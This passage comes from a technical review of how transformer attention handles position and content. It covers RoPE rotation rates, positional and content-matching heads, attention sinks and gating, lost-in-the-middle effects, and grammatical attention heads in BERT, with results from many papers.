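Barbero and colleagues also proved that a single head without a positional encoding can't do this. Take a start marker followed by the same token twice. When the head attends from the last token, both copies have identical keys, so they receive equal weights of at most one half. The proof assumes that no earlier layer has made the two copies different. Gemma's previous-token head is in the first layer, so that assumption holds for it. In GPT-2, learned position vectors make the copies different before the first layer.

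### Why slow pairs suit matching by content

A head that attends to nouns about water should attend to "river" whether it is four or four hundred tokens back. Slow pairs suit this because rotation hardly changes their contribution over such distances. Barbero and colleagues therefore suspect that Gemma uses them to match content.

One of Gemma's heads combines both uses. At the "m" of "I'm", the head attends to the apostrophe just before it. If the previous token isn't an apostrophe, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text, which acts as an attention sink. A fast-turning group of pairs detects an apostrophe in the previous position. The default to the start marker comes mainly from one slow pair, which adds about 25 to the raw dot product for the start marker and subtracts about 85 for ordinary tokens. The final score is about 7 for an apostrophe in the previous position,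 about 2 for the start marker, and roughly 0 or less for everything else.

This slow pair turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, or about a quarter turn over Gemma's 8,000-token context. In a much longer text, its contribution would eventually change sign. Barbero and colleagues proved that, for a head with a single rotating pair, a long enough text can always make matching by content fail. Llama 3's larger base slows most of the pairs, so the problem appears only in longer texts.

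They also tried stopping some of the rotation altogether. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with a context of 8,192 tokens on two datasets, Wikipedia and a collection of instructions and answers called FlanV2:

| Positional encoding | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Only the fastest quarter of pairs rotates | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Standard RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
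| Fastest quarter does not rotate | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| RoPE with a base of 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Slowest quarter does not rotate | 4.441 | 6.442 |

Stopping the slowest quarter gave the best result on both datasets, but the gain over standard RoPE was only 0.5% on Wikipedia and almost nothing on FlanV2. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need those rotations, at least at this length, but weaker evidence that they do harm. Stopping the fastest quarter did little damage. The remaining pairs still turn by up to 0.1 radians per token, which may be enough to distinguish neighbouring tokens if the arrows are long.

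### Can one head track position and content at once?

Barbero and colleagues identified positional and content-matching heads mostly by looking at attention patterns. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines the two behaviors exactly, by keeping the current token fixed and rearranging the vectors of the earlier ones. A head is acting positionally if each position keeps the same attention score whichever token stands there, and symbolically (the paper's term for matching content) if the scores move with the tokens.

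If "river" and the second "the" were swapped in the "river bank" example, a content-matching head would still give "river" a score of 2, while a positional head would give that score to "the", because it would now be where "river" was.

Write a(k, j) for the score that token k would get at position j, so that the actual scores are a(j, j). Urrutia and colleagues' result uses two averages over all choices of j and k:

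- D_pos is the average of (a(k, j) − a(j, j))², the effect of putting a different token in the same position. It is zero for a purely positional head.
- D_con is the average of (a(j, k) − a(j, j))², the effect of moving the same token to a different position. It is zero for a pure content-matching head.

They proved that the variance of the actual scores can't exceed the sum of the two:

Var(a(j, j)) ≤ D_pos + D_con

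The proof compares the scores of any two tokens, j and k, in two steps. It first replaces j with k in j's position, then moves k to its own position. If neither step changes the score much, the scores of j and k must be close. If all the scores are close, softmax gives the tokens nearly equal weights.

The scores 2, 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.67. If they come from a pure content-matching head, D_con is 0 and D_pos is 1.33, so the inequality holds easily. If D_con and D_pos were both 0.01, the variance could be at most 0.02, so the scores would be nearly equal. A head that is close to both purely positional and purely content-matching on a given input must therefore attend almost uniformly. The theorem doesn't rule out a head like Gemma's apostrophe head, which depends on both position and content and so meets neither definition.

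To measure real heads, Urrutia and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a list of 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They swapped pairs of statements and compared the average attention to the two positions before and after the swap. If a head's average weights on the two positions are in the proportion 0.9 to 0.1 and stay that way after the swap, its positional score is 1 and its content score is 0.22. If the proportion reverses, its positional score is 0.22 and its content score is 1. A head that attends equally to both positions gets 1 on both scores.

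Heads in early layers tended to be positional, and heads in later layers tended to match content. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads, as the theorem would suggest. Content matching dominated when the question concerned the first statement, and positional behaviour became more common as the relevant statement moved towards the end. The same head can therefore be positional on one input and match content on another.

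Urrutia and colleagues also calculated the scores for each rotating pair separately. Slow pairs matched content, and moderately fast ones attended by position. The same pattern held in Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 models of up to 3 billion parameters. The very fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, which indicates nearly uniform attention. This seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' finding that the fastest pairs build previous-token heads, but the difference may come from averaging over whole statements. Each statement is several tokens long, and the fastest pair makes a full turn in about six tokens, so the average could hide sharp differences between tokens within a statement.

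These results are correlations. To test cause and effect, Urrutia and colleagues trained tiny models with one layer, one head and one rotating pair, and set the pair's rotation rate themselves. In one task, the model had to return the symbol at a given position in a list of 32. In another, it had to find a given symbol, wherever it was, and return the number attached to it. The positional task needed a relatively fast rotation, and the content task needed a slow one or none. With an unsuitable rate, accuracy fell most for answers in the middle of the list in the positional task and near the ends in the content task.

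A third task required finding the most recent of several occurrences of a symbol. No model with a single rotating pair solved it, but a head with two pairs could. One pair doesn't rotate and raises the score of every matching symbol. The other rotates slowly enough that its cosine falls steadily across the whole list, which gives the latest match a small advantage. So a head can combine content and position by using a different pair for each, although the two are still added into a single score.

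Jerad and colleagues found a drawback to this sharing in small transformers trained on artificial languages. On a task that needed only the previous symbol, models with RoPE stayed accurate on longer strings than models without positional encoding did, for six of the seven bases tested. On a task that depended on which symbol came first in the string, the RoPE models did worse for all seven bases. They also did worse when they had to detect a particular pair of neighbouring symbols anywhere in the string. RoPE seems to have acted as a limited bias towards nearby tokens, which hurt performance when distance should not have mattered.

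### What happens as the context grows

The conflict becomes harder to avoid in long contexts. Wu and colleagues describe two ways a head can fail. In semantic reversal, a change in distance reverses which of two keys a query scores higher, though the tokens are the same. In their example, a query at "country" scores "France" above "chair" at one distance and below it at another. In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one token changes its score too little to distinguish neighbouring positions.

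An invented head with two rotating pairs shows how the failures are related. Let D be the score of "river" minus the score of "rose" when both stand m tokens back:

D(m) = cos(0.0001m) + A cos(m)

The number A sets the size of the fast pair's contribution. Over the first few hundred tokens, the slow pair stays close to 1, and D behaves like this:

| A | Lowest value of D | Share of distances at which "rose" wins | Largest change from one token to the next |
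|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 27% | 1.44 |

Without the fast pair, the head cannot tell neighbouring positions apart. If the fast pair is too strong, the preference for "river" reverses at about a quarter of all distances. A value of 0.5 for the fast pair avoids both problems up to 10,472 tokens. By that distance the slow pair has fallen to 0.5, and beyond it the preference can reverse at this setting too.

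Wu and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a given query and two given keys, they set a limit on how often the head's preference between the keys may reverse, and a minimum change in score between neighbouring positions, relative to the size of the vectors. Under certain conditions, the head can't meet both requirements once the context exceeds some length.

The theorem's conditions are strict. The queries and keys must stay the same as the context grows, and D must follow a bell curve closely enough as the distance varies. The rates of rotation must form a geometric series, which they don't in Llama 3.1. The chosen tolerance for reversals must fall within a certain range. Below the limit, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the head works.

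The theorem also has little bearing on the context lengths in use today. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a length at which a limit is certain to exist if the other conditions hold. With Llama 3's original settings and the constants from one of their checks, that length is nearly 3 billion tokens. A particular head could reach its limit much earlier, but the theorem alone can't explain failures at 16,000 tokens.

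Their experiments address those failures more directly. They took queries and keys from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while the models ran 49 task settings, then calculated how the scores would change at other distances. Reasoning tasks were more prone to reversal than the other settings, and tasks that involve finding one of several items were more prone to positional insensitivity. The two models' task rankings had a correlation of 0.66. The rankings differed sharply for one task, returning the item just before or after a given one. In Llama, it was among the tasks more prone to positional insensitivity, as its description would suggest, but in Qwen it was among those most prone to reversal.

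Wu and colleagues then rescaled the fast pairs without retraining the models. They weakened these pairs or stopped their rotation where reversal seemed to be the main risk, and strengthened them elsewhere. They changed 5% of the heads at first, and 10% in a second attempt on settings that had not improved. Of the 49 settings, accuracy rose in 31 for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 for Llama, by up to 25 points.

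These figures overstate the benefit. For each setting, Wu and colleagues reported the best of several adjustments, chosen on the same examples used to measure the gain. Most settings had only 25 examples. Qwen gained most on counting objects, where it went from one correct answer to six. On the task of finding a neighbouring item, every first-round adjustment to Qwen made it worse. A more convincing result comes from 150 questions about the topics of a conversation, where all three strengths of adjustment helped Qwen and the best raised its accuracy from 58% to 66%. But Wu and colleagues tried only the direction they had chosen from their diagnosis, so we don't know whether the opposite adjustment would have helped as much.

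### From one head to a whole model

Most of these proofs concern a single head, but a model has hundreds or thousands of heads (Qwen3-8B has 1,152). One head can track position while another matches content, and heads in later layers can combine their results. For example, a previous-token head at "rose" can copy in the information that the word before it was "river". A later head can then find "a word that follows river" by content alone, using slow pairs that work at almost any distance.

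If one head fails to distinguish two neighbouring positions, the output also may not change, because other heads may still distinguish them or the prediction may not depend on the difference. Wu and colleagues' measurements show which heads are vulnerable to this failure, but finding out whether it affects the output requires changing those heads and rerunning the model.

More heads may not solve the problem completely, because all of them use the same kind of rotation. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) proved in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that as the context grows, attention with RoPE stops favouring nearer positions over much farther ones and loses its consistent preferences between tokens. They conclude that multiple heads and layers don't overcome these limits. But their analysis considers only the length of the context, not its content,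 and a trained model can concentrate its content matching in the slowest-rotating pairs, as Gemma seems to.

Developers can also slow all the rotations down when they extend a model's context. This lets the pairs work over longer distances but makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, it should succeed when the useful patterns in long texts are roughly stretched versions of those in short ones. The paper finds that this is approximately true of natural language, which fits the power laws Barenholtz measured. Slowing the rotations should fail when the relevant distance stays fixed, as when the answer is always the next item in a list.

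A model can also be designed to divide the work between layers. Urrutia and colleagues describe RNoPE, a model that alternates layers that use RoPE with layers that have no positional encoding. Its developers had noticed that when tests hid one relevant fact in a long text, models without positional encoding gave that fact more attention than models with RoPE did. Alternating the layers improved performance, particularly on answering questions.

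## Why do the first tokens draw so much attention, and is the middle of a long text neglected?

Attention heads often give most of their attention to the first token of a text, even when that token is only a marker with no meaning. Many models also answer questions better when the relevant passage is near the start or end of a long prompt than when it is in the middle. Both effects favour the start, but the first is about where attention weights go, while the second is about which passages affect the answer.

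### The discovery of attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted chatbots to handle endless conversations without storing the keys and values of every earlier token. The obvious way to save memory is to store only the most recent ones. When they tried this with Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, its predictions collapsed:

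| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked almost as well as the original opening words, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but it made little difference which ones. Losing the first tokens harmed some models less than others. Falcon 7B's perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9.

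Xiao and colleagues traced the effect to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one. The head must therefore attend to something even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient target because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token is the only one that never receives information from another token.

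### How a head can do nothing

To see how this works, suppose a head at "bank" can attend only to a start marker and to "river". The marker has a score of 5 and a tiny value vector, (0.02, 0.01), while "river" has the value vector (4, 0). Before the head adds its output, the residual stream at "bank" is (3, 4).

| Situation | Weight on marker | Weight on "river" | Head's output | Stream afterwards |
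|---|---|---|---|---|
| "River" scores 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | (0.05, 0.01) | (3.05, 4.01) |
| "River" scores 10 | 0.007 | 0.993 | (3.97, 0.00) | (6.97, 4.00) |
| "River" scores 0, marker removed | – | 1 | (4, 0) | (7, 4) |

With the marker present, the head leaves the stream almost unchanged unless "river" is a strong match. Without it, the head copies "river" in full even though the match is poor. If many heads did this at once, they could easily ruin a prediction.

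Real sinks have the same features. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives them high attention scores.

To test whether heads need such a token, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In the ordinary model, 18% of heads did. When each head also had an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero, 73% of heads used that key as their sink and none used the first token, while the loss barely changed. When the extra key had a large value instead, the heads mostly stopped using it and sinks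 reappeared at the first token. This is strong evidence that the heads were using the sink because it contributed little.

Gu and colleagues also removed the rule that weights sum to one. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−s), which turns each score s into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. The share of heads with sinks fell to 0.4%. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum brought it back up to 30%. In models with a billion parameters, the sigmoid cut the share from 45% to 2.5% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

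Models learn sinks during training. In the small models, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run, and they didn't emerge when there was too little training text. They appeared with every positional encoding that Gu and colleagues tried, including ALiBi, despite its distance penalty. They also don't depend on meaningful text. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. When the input was a single token repeated, no heads had one, because the first position then had the same vector as every other.

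### Do sinks also limit mixing?

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, propose that attention sinks also help keep the vectors at different positions distinct. Each head averages information from several positions, which makes the vectors more alike. Over many layers, this could blur distinctions that the model needs. A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing.

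If this is right, sinks should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the start marker more than 80% of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Models of 120 million parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, had almost no sinks when the training context was 128 tokens but many when it was longer.

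However, using their lower threshold, Gu and colleagues found stronger sinks in larger models in only one of the five model families they examined. A longer context also contains more irrelevant tokens, so a sink would be more useful to a head even if mixing were not a problem.

In a more direct test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the effect spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. But removing the marker can break a model that always had one in training. In one of their own small models, it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so Gemma may have been failing more generally. The mixing theory is plausible and fits the simpler explanation, since a model would limit mixing by switching heads off, but the experiments don't show that mixing is why models learn sinks.

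Some sinks may also do more than absorb attention. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. One kind had tiny values, as in the example above, while the other had values of ordinary length and passed the same information to many positions. Their attention patterns looked alike, so only the values and outputs could tell them apart. These were image models, but the result is a reason to check whether sinks in language models are empty, especially those at full stops, where models may store information about the preceding text.

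### Giving heads an off switch

If heads use sinks to do nothing, a model that lets them do nothing directly shouldn't need sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a sigmoid computed from the current token's vector. When the gate is near zero, the head adds nothing, wherever its attention went. They compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token:

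| Gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On each head's output, separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| On each head's output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the values, before the head combines them | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| On each head's output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The gate that couldn't close left the sink almost intact, as the off-switch explanation predicts. But it still improved perplexity, so the better predictions didn't come only from removing sinks.

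A sink and a gate can even be mathematically equivalent. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this for a sink that consists only of a learned score b, with no value. Let L be the logarithm of Σ exp(sⱼ) over the real tokens. Adding the sink multiplies every real token's weight by the same gate:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(b − L))

In the two-token example, b is 5. When "river" scores 0, L is 0 and the gate is 0.007. When "river" scores 10, the gate is 0.993. These gate values are the weights in the table above.

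Developers have started using such designs. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 has a gate in its full-attention layers, which make up a quarter of the model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes a similar gate in Kimi K3. Findings about sinks in Llama 2 or Llama 3 may not apply to these models.

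Removing sinks doesn't necessarily help a model use long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained their models on contexts of 32,000 tokens and tested them at that length on RULER, a set of long-context tests. The version with the gate scored 79.8, and the version without it scored 79.5. When they stretched the context to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gate raised the score from 31.7 to 58.8. So sinks seem to do little harm within the trained length, but a model that depends on them adapts poorly when its positional encoding changes.

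Rizwan and colleagues measured attention sinks and position effects separately and found that they changed independently. Their models had only about a million parameters, and gating didn't affect them the way published work had reported, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence that models neglect the middle comes from *Lost in the Middle*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023). They gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were the most relevant ones a search system could find that didn't. They then moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list.

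Accuracy was usually highest when the useful passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference could exceed 20 percentage points. The model answered 88.3% of questions correctly with only the useful passage and 56.1% with no passages. When the useful passage was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages, accuracy could fall below 56.1%.

An instruction came before the passages, so the first passage wasn't at the start of the prompt, where the sink usually is. The advantage of coming first therefore extended well beyond the sink token.

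Liu and colleagues also tested simple lookup by giving models up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asking for the identifier paired with a given key. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, but the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the pair was in the worst position. Putting the key both before and after the list raised that model's accuracy to 100%, presumably because the causal mask keeps a key that appears only after the list from affecting how the model represents the list. The same change made little difference on the Wikipedia questions, perhaps because finding the right passage requires more than matching an identifier.

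The U shape wasn't universal even then. Llama 2 7B favoured only the end, while the 13-billion and 70-billion versions favoured both ends.

### Position effects in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models. They used 20 documents and 500 questions per language, with the useful document in one of five positions. These are the differences between the best and worst positions, in percentage points:

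| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did slightly better at the ends than in the middle, but the differences were far smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Some of the remaining difference may be chance, since even a model with no bias would usually show a small gap between its best and worst positions, and 2.1 points is only about ten questions. Reasoning at length before answering made the DeepSeek models' accuracy more even across positions.

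This test is easier than the original because Li and colleagues chose the other documents at random, while Liu and colleagues chose ones that looked relevant. That may explain part of the improvement. Twenty documents are also a small fraction of what current models accept, so the results don't show that a model uses the middle of a million-token prompt equally well.

On multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues found instead that models generally did best when the correct answer was the first option. In the most extreme case, moving the correct answer from A to B lowered Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy by 56.9 points. Part of this effect may be a preference for the letter A.

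Position may matter less in practical search systems than these tests suggest. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which position had a marginal effect, because misleading passages also appeared in the favoured positions. A model that makes better use of whatever comes first will also be misled more by a bad passage there.

### When question and answer share no words

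A model can often find a passage by looking for words from the question. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes this shortcut. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?*, tested open models on NoLiMa and on RULER, after further training with contexts of 16,000 tokens:

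| Model | Test | Up to 16,000 tokens | 24,000 to 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | NoLiMa | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RULER | 87.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NoLiMa | 26.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RULER | 87.6% | 72.2% |

NoLiMa scores fell by more than half in the longer texts, while RULER scores fell much less. The tests differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that matching words make long contexts seem much easier to use than they are.

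These scores combine all positions, so they can't be used to tell whether the middle was worst. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of distance by replacing the relevant sentence with a misleading one of the same type and measuring how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preference changed little when the sentence was far from the question in a long text. On this test, then, the models had trouble with distant text in general.

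### Does the causal mask cause the U shape?

One proposed cause is the model's architecture, which can produce a U shape even before training, with tokens at the start and end of a text having more influence than those in the middle. The first token can influence the last through every token in between, while later tokens have fewer such routes. The residual stream also connects each token directly to its own final vector, which favors the last token when the model predicts the next one.

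Take four tokens, and suppose every head spreads its attention equally over the tokens available to it. As in attention rollout, let each new vector be half the old vector and half the attention output. The final vector at the fourth token then contains these shares of the original tokens:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
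| 3 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With one layer, only the last token has an advantage. With two layers, the first token gains an advantage over those in the middle, and a third layer increases that advantage.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives such a U shape for deep untrained transformers and reports that the dip in the middle grew deeper, relative to the influence of the most recent tokens, during the first 100 steps of training. The paper calls the effect a structural inevitability, but that is too strong for trained models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 show only small differences between positions in English, and Llama 2 7B showed no advantage for the start of the text, although it has the same mask as the larger Llama 2 models. The mask may create an initial bias, but training can evidently reduce it.

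Liu and colleagues tested encoder-decoder models, whose encoders have no causal mask. The score of one such model, Flan-UL2, varied by only 1.9 points between positions when the prompt was within its trained length of 2,048 tokens, which supports a role for the mask. But the U shape appeared with longer prompts, so the mask can't be the only cause.

### Does positional encoding cause it?

Positional encoding can explain a preference for recent text more easily than a preference for the start. MPT-30B-Instruct had a U-shaped accuracy curve in Liu and colleagues' tests even though it uses ALiBi, which penalizes the start of a text most. RoPE's problems in long contexts could weaken the influence of distant text, but that wouldn't explain why models use text at the start better than text in the middle.

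Even the preference for recent text develops during training. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch and gave them 500 common tokens in random order, then repeated the sequence. In a selected group of heads, attention scores had no overall slope with distance before training. After 3,000 steps, scores rose by an average of about 0.003 for each token closer to the current one. Over 500 tokens, that adds 1.5 to a score, which gives the nearer of two otherwise equal tokens about 4.5 times the weight. These models learn their position vectors, which start out random, so the preference that the encoding allows comes from training. Some heads in the lower layers also learned to favour the start.

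### Does training text contain too little long context?

Long training sequences don't guarantee much practice at using distant text. Developers usually pack several documents into one sequence, and often prevent tokens from attending to other documents. With that restriction, if a 16,000-token sequence contains four documents of 4,000 tokens each, no token has more than 4,000 tokens of usable context. Even when a single document fills the whole sequence, the first quarter of its tokens have less than 4,000 tokens of context.

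Zhu and colleagues found that, in a real training stream with sequences of 16,000 tokens, 72.6% of the training loss came from tokens with less than about 4,000 tokens of earlier text from the same document. They then gave the other tokens extra weight without changing the text, which raised those tokens' share of the loss from 27.4% to 30.3%.

This small adjustment improved NoLiMa and RULER scores in all seven models tested, both within and beyond the trained length. Llama 3.1 8B's NoLiMa score rose from 30.7% to 36.4% at lengths up to 16,000 tokens and from 14.3% to 20.8% beyond that. Qwen2.5 7B gained only about one point in each range. Llama's use of evidence improved mostly where the evidence was thousands of tokens from the question. Each pair of models started from the same point and trained on the same text, so these results are good evidence that a shortage of long-context targets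 limits the use of distant text.

But the shortage alone can't explain the U shape. When the question comes at the end of a prompt, the start is farther away than the middle, so a model whose only problem was too little training on distant text should do worst with information at the start.

The kind of retrieval a model is trained to do might supply the rest of the explanation. In another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that tasks requiring long-term retrieval made models favour the start, while tasks weighted towards recent items made them favour the end. Training on both produced the U shape. They also found that attention sinks encouraged a preference for the start, and *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites other work that links the first token's prominence to the U shape. So sinks may contribute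 to the position effect, although the two are distinct.

If the task's demands matter this much, ordinary text might not show the same pattern as a prompt full of competing documents. Barenholtz's results fit that view. When he compared sentences at equal distances, a sentence's place in the context made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B's predictions.

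## Do attention heads follow grammatical relations?

Some attention heads link words to their grammatical partners much more often than a rule based on distance would. Each typically covers one or two kinds of relation, and no single head comes close to parsing whole sentences. Most of the evidence comes from BERT and other encoders. In models that predict the next word, part of what looks like grammar may be attention to the previous word.

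### Dependency relations

A dependency relation is a labelled grammatical link between two words, a parent and a child that depends on it. (Linguists usually call the parent the "head", which has nothing to do with attention heads.) Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, use the example "He sat on the chair". In Universal Dependencies, a common annotation scheme, this sentence has four links:

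| Parent | Child | Relation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | He | Subject | nsubj |
| sat | chair | Noun that adds a place, time or similar detail | obl |
| chair | on | Preposition | case |
| chair | the | Determiner | det |

Every word except "sat" has exactly one parent, so the links form a tree. Other schemes link the same words differently. In the older Stanford Dependencies, "on" is the child of "sat" and the parent of "chair", so "sat" links directly to "on", whereas in Universal Dependencies the path from "sat" to "on" goes through "chair".

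### Comparing heads with a fixed distance

To test whether a head follows a grammatical relation, researchers run the model on sentences annotated with these relations. For each pair of words in the relation, they check whether one word gives the most attention to the other. The share of pairs that pass is the head's attachment score for that relation. For example, if a head at "chair" gives "sat" a weight of 0.5, "on" 0.3 and "the" 0.2, it scores a hit for the link with "sat" and a miss for the link with "the". The result would be the same if the weight on "sat" were 0.95.

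A head can score well without responding to grammar, because grammatical partners are often a predictable distance apart. In Wall Street Journal text, for example, always choosing the word right after a determiner finds its noun 51.7% of the time. Researchers therefore compare each head with a baseline that always chooses the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that works best for that relation.

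Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran this test on the 144 heads of BERT-base. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar one on the 384 heads of BERT-large, with different texts and Universal Dependencies. These are the best heads' scores, in per cent:

| Relation | BERT-base | Fixed distance | BERT-large | Fixed distance |
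|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Auxiliary verb | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

Distance can't explain the scores for direct objects and determiners. For adjectives and adverbs, the best heads do only slightly better than always choosing the word at a fixed distance. Picking the best of several hundred heads raises the scores somewhat, but when Htut and colleagues did the same for a BERT-large with random weights, the scores were only 11–22%.

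They also tested RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer and on more text. It scored lower than BERT-large on all six relations, including direct objects, where it scored 69.3%. Better training evidently doesn't always produce heads that follow grammar more closely.

Some heads can follow a grammatical relation over varying distances. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, describes a BERT head that links "its" to "plant" across five intervening tokens. She takes such heads as evidence that language models handle part of grammar in a nearly discrete way, much as a rule would. The match with grammar is imperfect, though, since Clark and colleagues' best head for possessives found the right word 80.5% of the time.

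When a head's relation doesn't apply, the head often attends to BERT's separator token, which then seems to act as an attention sink. In the head for direct objects, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. The test leaves out the separator, but Clark and colleagues found that this made little difference to most heads' scores.

### Whole sentences

Across all grammatical relations, the best single head in BERT-base found the correct parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues also built a complete tree from each head's attention weights. Even with the correct root of each sentence supplied, the trees were barely better than simple chains that linked each word to the next.

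The heads contain more grammatical information in combination. Clark and colleagues trained small classifiers to find each word's parent:

| Information available to the classifier | Correct parents |
|---|---|
| Attention weights from all heads | 61% |
| Attention weights and the identities of the two words | 77% |
| Same, but from a BERT with mostly random weights | 30% |
| Word identities and distance, without attention | 58% |

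Attention therefore provides a good deal of grammatical information beyond word identity and distance. But these classifiers learned how to combine the heads from annotated sentences, so their success doesn't prove that BERT combines them the same way.

### Removing heads from translation models

A head can follow a relation without mattering to the model's output. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested which heads a translation model could do without. They studied the encoders of transformers that translated from English, each with 48 heads. They called a head syntactic if its score for a relation was at least 10% higher than the score from always guessing that relation's most common distance.

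In an English–Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best heads linked objects to their verbs 84% of the time, compared with 46% for always picking the token at a fixed distance. They linked subjects to their verbs 70% of the time, compared with 45% for the fixed distance. In a model trained on a standard translation dataset, the subject score was 52%, compared with 35%. Voita and colleagues suspect the subject score was higher for the subtitle model because subtitles have more varied subjects. About 53% of the subjects in the subtitles were in the first or second person ("I", "you"), compared with 9% in the other dataset, and Russian verbs change their endings to match the subject.

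The researchers then continued training with a penalty on the number of active heads, which switched many heads off. With only four of its 48 encoder heads left, the subtitle model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by just 0.25 points from about 32. When 17 heads remained, they still included every type the researchers had identified: heads for neighbouring words, heads for grammatical relations, and one that attended to the rarest word in the sentence. As the number fell further, some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations too.

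This is good evidence that the identified functions are useful for translation. It doesn't show that the original model depended on those particular heads, because the encoder kept training during the removal and could adapt.

### Two-step paths in models that predict the next word

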